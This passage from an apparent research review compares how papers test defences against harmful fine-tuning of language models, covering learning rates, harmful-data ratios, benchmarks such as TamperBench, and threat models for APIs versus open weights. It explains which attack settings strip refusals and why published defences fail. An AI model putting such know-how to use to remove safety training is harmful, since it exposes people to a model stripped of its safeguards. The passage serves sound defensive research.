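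| Llama 2-Chat 7B | Average harmfulness (1–5) | Answers without a refusal phrase | General ability (MT-Bench, 1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.058 | 3.03% | 6.31 |
| After 100 harmful examples | 4.66 | 95.76% | 4.54 |
| With Safe LoRA | 1.055 | 3.03% | 6.34 |

This test can't show whether the repair would be useful to a customer. When Hsu and colleagues projected every LoRA layer, the repaired model scored almost the same as the original on all three measures. A provider could get almost the same scores by discarding the customer's update and returning the original model. Because the fine-tuning file contains only harmful examples, the test has no ordinary task on which discarding the update would count as a failure.

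Hsu and colleagues therefore ran a second test, which gives much better evidence for the defence. They added the same 100 examples to 1,000 dialogues with summaries. Harmfulness rose to 2.63 without a defence and 1.297 with Safe LoRA. The summaries' overlap with reference summaries was 34% for the original model, 50.66% after fine-tuning and 49.79% after Safe LoRA was applied, so the customer kept nearly all the benefit of fine-tuning.

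The two tests also show how much ordinary data weakens the attack. Both used the same harmful examples, learning rate, batch size and number of epochs, but the share of answers without a refusal phrase was 95.76% in the first and 45.45% in the second.

### Seven setups compared

The table gives the main or default settings. Where a paper covers several models or tasks, the table lists those used for the results described here. For BECON, it lists the open-weight test.

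| Source | Starting model | Harmful data and ratio | Training and learning rate | Judge | Ordinary task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues (survey) | Llama 2 7B base, freshly aligned | BeaverTails, varied | LoRA, 1 × 10⁻⁵ | BeaverTails moderation model | Film reviews |
| Nguyen and colleagues (Antibody) | Llama 2 7B base, freshly aligned | BeaverTails, 20% | LoRA, 1 × 10⁻⁵ | BeaverTails moderation model | School mathematics |
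| BECON | Llama 2 7B | Harmful data only, 100% | LoRA, 1 × 10⁻⁵ and higher | Safety classifier | None |
| Yi and colleagues (SafeGrad) | Gemma 3 4B, released chat model | BeaverTails, 10% | LoRA, 1 × 10⁻⁵ | Llama Guard 3 | Film reviews |
| *Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* | Llama 3.1 8B, released chat model | Anthropic red-teaming data, 10% | LoRA, 4 × 10⁻⁵ | DeepSeek-V3, yes or no | General instructions |
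| Hsu and colleagues (Safe LoRA) | Llama 2-Chat 7B | Qi and colleagues' 100 examples, 100% or about 9% | LoRA, 5 × 10⁻⁵ | GPT-4, 1 to 5 | None, or dialogue summaries |
| RepNoise | Llama 2-Chat 7B | BeaverTails, 100% | One epoch, 3–8 × 10⁻⁵ | Safety classifier, 0 to 1 | None |

LoRA is the most common fine-tuning method, and many papers use the BeaverTails dataset, but the setups are otherwise only loosely similar. Even the learning rate is hard to standardise, because models differ in how easily they lose their refusals. Hsu and colleagues needed a rate of 10⁻³ to break Llama 3 8B with the 100 examples, 20 times the rate that broke Llama 2.

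### Can results cross from one test to another?

An average harmfulness score usually can't be converted into a harmful score, the share of answers that a classifier marks unsafe. An average of 2.63 could mean that about 41% of answers scored 5 and the rest scored 1, or that 63% scored 3 and 37% scored 2, with no fully harmful answers. A classifier would give these two models very different harmful scores, even though their averages are the same.

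Hsu and colleagues also report the share of answers without a refusal phrase, which at least gives a percentage. But the percentages don't transfer either. Three of the papers tested SafeInstr, the simple defence from Bianchi and colleagues that adds safety examples to the customer's file:

| Test | Harmful or unrefused answers, no defence | With SafeInstr |
|---|---|---|
| Hsu and colleagues, harmful data only | 95.8% | 1.2% |
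| Yi and colleagues, 10% harmful | 51.0% | 16.7% |
| *Push-Pull Distributional Alignment*, 10% harmful | 42.6% | 41.6% |

SafeInstr looks nearly perfect in the first test and almost useless in the last. The amount of safety data doesn't explain why it did best in the first, because Hsu and colleagues added only one safety example for every ten harmful ones, while Yi and colleagues added one for every harmful example. The first result also fits poorly with the 2023 study, in which the same one-to-ten ratio gave GPT-3.5 Turbo only modest protection. The models and judges differ, and either could matter.

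Results can vary almost as much within the mixed-data family. When film reviews were the ordinary task and 20% of the data was harmful, Lisa's harmful score was 22.94% in the Antibody experiments and 43.3% in the SafeGrad ones. Both teams used LoRA, a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵ and 1,000 examples from closely related sources, but they differed in the starting model, the judge, the number of epochs and the amount of safety data. Comparing Lisa's score from one paper with a new defence's score from the other could easily mislead a reader about which was better.

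### Why researchers reuse the same settings

Published code and data make it easy to copy an existing test. Hsu and colleagues took the safety examples for two rival defences from those defences' public repositories, and Yi and colleagues reused Rosati and colleagues' dataset. Reviewers also expect comparisons with earlier methods, and a researcher who keeps the old test settings can run those methods as published instead of retuning each one.

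Cost matters too. To compare five methods at six harmful ratios, with three seeds and 699 test prompts, Nguyen and colleagues had to judge

5 × 6 × 3 × 699 = 62,910 answers

for a single table. A free classifier makes that practical for a university group, and LoRA keeps the 90 training runs affordable.

Results are easiest to compare when two papers share a setup completely. The undefended Llama 2 has the same harmful score and mathematics accuracy, to two decimal places, in the Antibody experiments and in BECON's fine-tuning API test, so the researchers probably reused the runs or repeated them exactly. A reader can reasonably compare Antibody's harmful score of 1.24% with BECON's 3.72%, although Antibody also intervenes in every customer's fine-tuning.

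Testing a defence only at the shared default settings can also make it look stronger than it is. When Nguyen and colleagues raised the learning rate or trained for longer, Booster's harmful score climbed quickly, a weakness that would mostly not have shown up at the usual settings. Antibody's score stayed below 10% for up to 100 epochs but began to rise significantly at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴.

### TamperBench

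Huang and colleagues had called for a standard benchmark in their survey. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, built one for open-weight models, developing it from a 2025 framework called SafeTuneBed. They first compared how researchers had tested four well-known defences, including TAR and Vaccine. None of the six safety and ability tests in their comparison had been used on more than one of the defences.

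TamperBench covers nine attacks, most of which change the weights. To give each attack a serious chance, a search program tries 40 combinations of training settings for every pairing of model and attack. It keeps the most harmful result, provided that the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, falls by no more than 10% of its starting value, for example from 45% to 40.5%. StrongREJECT, an automatic judge, scores the answers from 0 to 1 for whether they comply and how specific and convincing they are.

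The limit on lost ability was important because, without it, the search found settings for full fine-tuning that made Qwen3 8B look very harmful but cut its MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. Such a model agrees to every request but is much less able to carry them out.

Hossain and colleagues tested 21 models of up to 8 billion parameters. For every model, at least one attack raised the harm score above 0.74. The most effective attack on average, at 0.84, trained models to give in to jailbreak prompts, but plain full fine-tuning reached 0.82 and LoRA 0.81. The simple methods of 2023 were therefore still nearly as effective as anything newer. In early tests on a 32-billion- and a 70-billion-parameter model, they found no sign that larger models resist attacks better.

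Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had released with defences built in. TAR did best, lowering the worst-case score by 0.12, but it scored 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defences from their published descriptions. Against harmful attacks, Booster and three others ended within 0.04 of the undefended score on both Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B.

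Many of these defences had done well in their developers' own tests, so Hossain and colleagues tried a much weaker attack, with 2% harmful data and at most 64 training steps. They also searched for better settings for two of the defences. Under these conditions, Booster lowered the harm score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3 8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the Llama 3 8B base model. Against the full-strength LoRA attack, the harm score was at least 0.82 with every version of both defences. The published successes are therefore compatible with the benchmark failures, because a defence can work well against a small, diluted attack and do almost nothing against an attacker who freely chooses the data and settings.

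The benchmark is deliberately harsh. Keeping the best of 40 attempts will favour some runs that scored high by luck, but this matters less than it would in an ordinary measurement because an attacker with the weights can also try 40 times. Another objection is that most of the rebuilt defences used settings chosen for other models.

Defences should be scored on more than one test, even when papers share a benchmark. Across the attacked models, increases in StrongREJECT scores correlated at only 0.54 with increases on a test based on Qi and colleagues' forbidden-use categories. Hossain and colleagues treat this as support for reporting StrongREJECT alone, but with a correlation of that size, two tests could easily rank defences differently.

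TamperBench can also simulate attacks through fine-tuning APIs, but its main experiments assume that the attacker has the weights. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) introduced HarmTune, a smaller toolkit that lets API providers try several known attacks on their own service. HarmTune also relies on StrongREJECT, and the strongest attack already scores close to the maximum, so the toolkit may need a harder test to measure stronger attacks.

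### When every defence fails

*A Few Steps Further* (2026) applies a single attack recipe to six defences and four models and measures harm as training continues. Harmfulness rose in all 72 runs on defended models. At the highest learning rate on Llama 3.1, every defended model's final harmfulness was within 0.013 of the undefended model's. The practical advice is to measure harm throughout the attack and to run the same attack on an undefended model for comparison.

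Such uniform failure makes it hard to rank defences by how well they resist harmful fine-tuning. In *INSEP* (2026), a 100-step attack on a one-billion-parameter Llama model left every defence within 0.07 of the undefended score. Refusal ablation, which edits the weights without training, separated the same defences by as much as 0.83. The researchers therefore left harmful fine-tuning out of their main evaluation, but warned that a defence that passes their tests may still fail against it. This is reasonable for studying ablation, but anyone deciding whether to release a model's weights still needs to know how its defences perform against harmful fine-tuning.

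## Which threat-model assumptions were kept

A defence that fails against an attacker who has the weights may still be useful to a provider that runs the training itself, so readers need to know which attacker a test assumes. Researchers have changed their assumptions about the attacker considerably since 2023.

Huang and colleagues' survey, *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, gives the fullest account of the usual threat model for fine-tuning APIs. In that model, the customer chooses only the data, while the provider controls the training and may filter or change the data. Huang and colleagues write that the first papers had not explicitly constructed a threat model, but this is unfair to at least Qi and colleagues, who limited their attacker to the vendor's own training method. Li and colleagues sort attackers by what they can access (the training data,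 the weights, a shared adapter or a fine-tuning service) and say the most common assumption is that the attacker controls only the data.

The table compares the 2023 attacks with the usual practice in later defence papers, some of which depart from it.

| Assumption | 2023 attacks through APIs | 2023 attacks on open weights | Later API defence tests | Later open-weight defence tests | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
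| Who holds the weights | OpenAI | Attacker | Provider | Attacker | Kept |
| Who sets the training options | OpenAI, apart from epochs | Attacker | Provider | Attacker | Attacker's control dropped for APIs |
| Share of harmful data | Usually 100%, or 0% in benign runs | Usually 100% | Usually 5–25% | Usually 100% | Mixed file added for APIs |
| Inspection of the data | OpenAI's filter, at first ineffective | None | Allowed but often left out | None | Kept in principle |
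| Attacker's budget | From $0.20 to about $245 | Up to about $200 | One fixed run | From one run to dozens | Kept small for APIs, raised for open weights |
| Ordinary skills | General benchmarks | General benchmarks | The customer's task | General benchmarks | Customer's task added |
| Starting model | Released chat model | Released chat model | Freshly aligned or released chat model | Model with a defence built in | Fresh alignment added |
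| What counts as harm | Answering forbidden requests | Answering forbidden requests | Answering forbidden requests | The same, or hazardous knowledge | Mostly kept |

For APIs, the attacker lost less control over training than the table may suggest. OpenAI's customers in 2023 could choose only the number of epochs, so the survey's attacker gives up only that choice. The survey's attacker has much less control than Yang and colleagues, who chose every setting.

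### Small supervised files and refusals

Most researchers still attack with supervised fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs. A typical API test uses 1,000 examples, 100 or 200 of them harmful, which is close to the 100 harmful examples that several groups used in 2023. Open-weight tests have grown larger. In *A Few Steps Further*, the attacker trains on 9,000 harmful pairs for three epochs, or 3,375 updates.

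This reliance on supervised training is starting to look dated. OpenAI has added preference training and reinforcement fine-tuning to its service, but Huang and colleagues note that researchers have done little work on defending preference training. A defence that reweights question-and-answer pairs has no obvious equivalent in reinforcement fine-tuning, where the customer supplies a grader instead.

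Researchers also still measure harm mainly by checking whether a model answers requests it should refuse. TAR, which targets hazardous knowledge, is the main exception. Later judges are better than a search for refusal phrases, but an answer with a high score wouldn't necessarily help anyone commit a crime.

Defenders have also gained an advantage since 2023, when attackers chose their data after the developer had finished its safety training. According to Huang and colleagues, RepNoise, TAR and Booster all assume that the defender has harmful examples of the same kind as the attacker's. Drawing both sides' examples from one dataset makes the test easy even if the questions differ, as RepNoise's failure on unfamiliar data showed. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that BECON may protect less well against kinds of harm missing from its training data.

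### Mixed data and the customer's task

The survey describes uploaded files with a single formula, in which p is the harmful ratio. Benign fine-tuning is the case p = 0, and the main attack of 2023 is the case p = 1. Most API tests use values in between, which the first papers had explored very little.

Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 1,000 examples without a special defence, using school mathematics as the ordinary task. The harmful score was 2.05% with clean data, 10.68% when 5% of the examples were harmful, and 27.85% when 25% were. The first 50 harmful examples added 8.6 points, more than twice as much as the last 50. Accuracy on the mathematics task fell only from 12.23% to 10.53%, so a provider that checked only this accuracy could easily miss the attack.

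Adding an ordinary task was an improvement, because without one a provider can "defend" a model by discarding the customer's training. But it also changed the meaning of stability, an older requirement. In *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, stability meant that the defended model stayed about as good as the original at ordinary tasks in general. Huang and colleagues use the term for performance on the customer's task. A test whose only ordinary task was labelling film reviews would not detect TAR's collapse in school mathematics.

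General ability matters even more when the attacker wants a usable model. The best-looking result in *A Few Steps Further* came from a defence called VAA, which kept harmfulness below 0.07 on a 0-to-1 scale throughout the attack on a model called Zephyr. However, the defended Zephyr scored 0.425 on general knowledge and reasoning questions before the attack, compared with 0.664 for the original. With VAA on Qwen3 8B, harmfulness rose to a peak of 0.363, but the model's score on those questions fell from 0.455 to 0.255 by the end of the run.

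Aligning a base model specifically for the tests also changes what the attack has to overcome. Huang and colleagues trained theirs on 1,000 safe answers, whereas Meta used roughly 100,000 safety examples and human feedback for Llama 2-Chat. Huang and colleagues' aligned model resisted harmful data only slightly better than one with no safety training. Testing a model with so little safety training may exaggerate how easily a commercial model would lose its refusals, although the gentle fine-tuning in these tests has the opposite effect.

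### The learning rate

Huang and colleagues fine-tuned at a learning rate of η = 10⁻⁵, partly because it did not raise the harmful score much. They present this as a reason a large provider would prefer that rate.

Keeping the learning rate low is sensible for a provider, which wants satisfied customers and safe models, runs the training, and can enforce a low rate at no extra expense. Kwak, Alssum and colleagues (2025) support this in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, which tests Llama models on harmless datasets, including Alpaca and Dolly. By choosing the learning rate, batch size and number of updates well, they cut unsafe answers from 16% to about 5% without hurting performance on the task. These figures are rough because they counted unsafe answers by searching for keywords.

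A low learning rate may even help against harmless examples picked because they damage safety. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* found that harmfulness on such data rose with the learning rate and levelled off above about 5 × 10⁻⁵. It recommends a lower rate as a simple protection.

A learning rate of 10⁻⁵ appeals to a provider because it has little effect on the harmful score, which gives an attacker with the weights a reason to try a higher one. A test at 10⁻⁵ alone measures the combined effect of the defence and the low learning rate, and the attacker can remove the second protection by raising the rate.

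The rate is also gentler than it looks, because these tests use LoRA. Under AdamW, the usual training algorithm, the first update moves each trained number by about η. In full fine-tuning at 10⁻⁵, each weight therefore moves by about 0.00001. LoRA moves the entries of its matrix B by that amount, but the model's weights change only by the product BA. If the entries of A are around 0.01 and the rank is 8, no weight can move by more than

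8 × 0.01 × 0.00001 = 0.0000008,

about a twelfth as far, before any scaling factor that the software applies. Yang and colleagues also trained at 10⁻⁵ in 2023, but with full fine-tuning and nothing except harmful data. The shared number hides a large difference in the strength of the attack.

Experiments that vary the rate show how much can depend on it. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, trained defended versions of Llama 3.1 8B to answer the WMDP biology questions again. They counted the updates each model needed to pass 60% accuracy, averaged over three runs:

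| Model | Accuracy at the start | η = 10⁻⁶ | η = 5 × 10⁻⁶ | η = 10⁻⁵ | η = 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 48.2% | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| RepNoise | 32.5% | Not within 510 | 40 | 30 | 33 |
| TAR | 29.0% | Not within 510 | 126 | 66 | 66 |

At the lowest rate, accuracy had barely moved after 510 updates, so a test of that rate alone would have suggested that TAR worked very well. A rate five times higher broke it in 126 updates. The table somewhat exaggerates how much the defences slowed the attack, because the undefended model started closer to 60%. The table also concerns hazardous knowledge, whereas most of the API tests concern refusals.

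Refusals can be just as sensitive to the learning rate, since BECON's harmful score also jumped at higher rates. The effect varies by defence. In *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), changing the learning rate moved the attack's success between 76.0% and 92.8% against Booster, but only between 66.4% and 69.6% against Vaccine.

Longer training can make up for a low learning rate. *A Few Steps Further* used three rates, starting at 10⁻⁵, and harmfulness rose in every defended run, though by as little as 0.022 in one and by 0.520 in another. It cites a rule of thumb from earlier security research that few realistic attackers can run 100 steps but not 1,000. The rule fits open weights well, but an API provider can limit the number of steps.

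Higher learning rates don't always help the attacker, because very aggressive training can ruin a model. But an attacker can find out which rates work by trial and error, which is why Hossain and colleagues searched 40 combinations of settings for each attack. Some commercial customers can now adjust the learning rate too, so a provider that relies on a defence tested at 10⁻⁵ should cap the rate or test the defence across the full range it allows.

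### Framing the provider, accidents and misuse

Huang and colleagues give two reasons why a customer's file might contain harmful data. The customer may have included it by accident, either without noticing or because they couldn't filter it out. Or the customer may want to frame the provider by deliberately breaking the model's safety training, asking it harmful questions and using the answers as evidence against the company. Huang and colleagues write that because the model runs on the provider's servers, the company can't deny its liability and might have to close the service. They consider accidents more common.

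The survey considers a customer who uploads harmful data by accident, which is a new case. The 2023 papers mainly considered deliberate attackers. Yang and colleagues, for example, imagined someone who wanted a capable model for writing malware or propaganda. Qi and colleagues also considered an innocent company, but its training data were harmless.

Framing the provider is the least convincing of these motives. The provider has the uploaded file, so it can show that the customer supplied the harmful examples. Huang and colleagues cited SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, as a sign of coming legal pressure, but the governor later vetoed it. A provider could still face bad publicity or an unsympathetic court.

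The usual measurements also fit this motive poorly. Someone who wants evidence needs only a few bad answers. With BECON, the harmful score in the API test was 3.72%, an excellent result by the standards of the field. If each prompt had an independent 3.72% chance of success, a customer who sent 100 of them would get at least one harmful answer with probability

1 − (1 − 0.0372)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 98%.

Reducing a model's harmful score from 24% to 4% makes it much less useful to a criminal but hardly hinders someone collecting screenshots of harmful answers. Even the undefended model trained on clean data, which scored 2.05%, would give at least one harmful answer in 100 prompts about 87% of the time.

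The motive also affects which attacks look important. Huang and colleagues criticize one covert method because its encoded answers couldn't serve as evidence in a lawsuit, but this wouldn't matter to a criminal who could decode them.

Accidents are much easier to believe, although probably not at the usual harmful ratios. A company would very likely notice if one in five of its training examples helped with a crime. A ratio of 1% or 2% is more plausible, and the weak attack that Hossain and colleagues ran with 2% harmful data still did damage. However, they had searched for the most damaging settings, which a company that included harmful data by accident would not do.

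In their survey, Huang and colleagues have more trouble explaining why anyone would attack an open-weight model. They ask why people would break a model they own, and why its developer should worry when the developer isn't clearly responsible for the altered model's output. In an appendix, they suggest that the attacker may want to blame the publisher for weak safety training. The 2023 papers explained more simply that the attacker wants to use the model and other people get hurt. Legal responsibility is a fair concern for a company, but it doesn't account for the harm to those people.

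Rosati and colleagues offer a better division, between a safety regime and a security regime. The safety regime has no adversary, and defences are meant to prevent accidents and limit liability. The security regime has motivated attackers with varying skill and money. Rosati and colleagues place their own defence, which makes training unstable, mainly in the safety regime, because they also proved that an attacker with enough knowledge can undo it. Most of the API tests also belong in the safety regime, even when their papers describe the customer as an attacker.

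### From APIs to open weights

The best argument for the inherited assumptions is that they describe a real business, in which a provider runs the training and customers combine their own data with a model it has already aligned. Huang and colleagues doubt that any defence can work once users control everything, because users can then train for longer. If they are right, it makes sense to concentrate on the setting where the defender has some power. Fixed settings also let readers compare defences, which matters when small changes in the setup can reverse a ranking.

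Huang and colleagues excluded safety training after the customer's fine-tuning, arguing that it would cost too much to run for every job and might damage performance on the customer's task. This restriction on the provider now looks unnecessary. *Safety at One Shot* later restored refusals with a single example, so cost is no longer a good reason to exclude such training.

The case against carrying API conclusions over to open weights follows from what each attacker can do. Suppose that A is the set of attacks open to an API customer, W the set open to someone with the weights, and H(a) the harmfulness that attack a produces in a particular model. The person with the weights can copy the provider's settings as well as choose others, so W contains everything in A and

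max H(a) over A ≤ max H(a) over W.

An attack that works with an API customer's limited powers will also work for someone who has the same model's weights. A defence that withstood every attack possible with the weights would therefore protect an API too. But a low harmful score in an API test doesn't rule out a higher score for an attacker with the weights, and a successful attack on open weights doesn't prove that a customer could do the same under a provider's rules.

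Researchers have sometimes overlooked the difference between attacking a fine-tuning service and fine-tuning downloaded weights. Huang and colleagues cite *BadLlama* and *Shadow Alignment* among the studies showing that fine-tuning services are open to attack, although both used only downloaded weights in their 2023 experiments. The conclusion was still correct, as Qi and colleagues, among others, had shown by attacking OpenAI's service directly.

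The inequality compares the best attacks, but real experiments try only a few, so an open-weight test isn't necessarily more severe than an API test. With BECON, five epochs of open-weight training on purely harmful data at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ gave a harmful score of 1.00%, lower than the 3.72% from the API test with only 20% harmful data. The amount of training probably explains the difference, since the open-weight score rose steeply with more epochs.

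Whether a defence can move between commercial APIs and open weights depends on when it is applied. Hossain and colleagues point out that only alignment-stage defences are part of the released model. Someone training at home can skip SafeGrad's changes to the gradient or Safe LoRA's repair afterwards. Antibody's alignment stage stays in the weights, but its reweighting of the customer's examples needs a cooperative provider. *A Few Steps Further* leaves out the reweighting when it classifies defences for open models. Antibody's low harmful scores in API tests depend on both parts, so they can't be attributed to the weights alone.

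Even alignment-stage defences need a new test before release. Hossain and colleagues found that an adapted version of TAR lowered the harm score on Llama 3 8B Instruct from 0.39 to 0.22 under their weak attack but was largely ineffective against their strong one. They also cite Casper and colleagues, who reviewed research on open-weight safety and observed that papers on new defences often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training steps, while tests by other researchers supported resistance to only several hundred.

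Despite these failures, the same defences may be useful to an API provider. If the provider limits the learning rate and the number of updates, screens the data and tests the finished model, the built-in defence may only need to withstand the small amount of harmful data that gets through. The provider would have to test the defence at its own settings, including the highest learning rate customers can choose.
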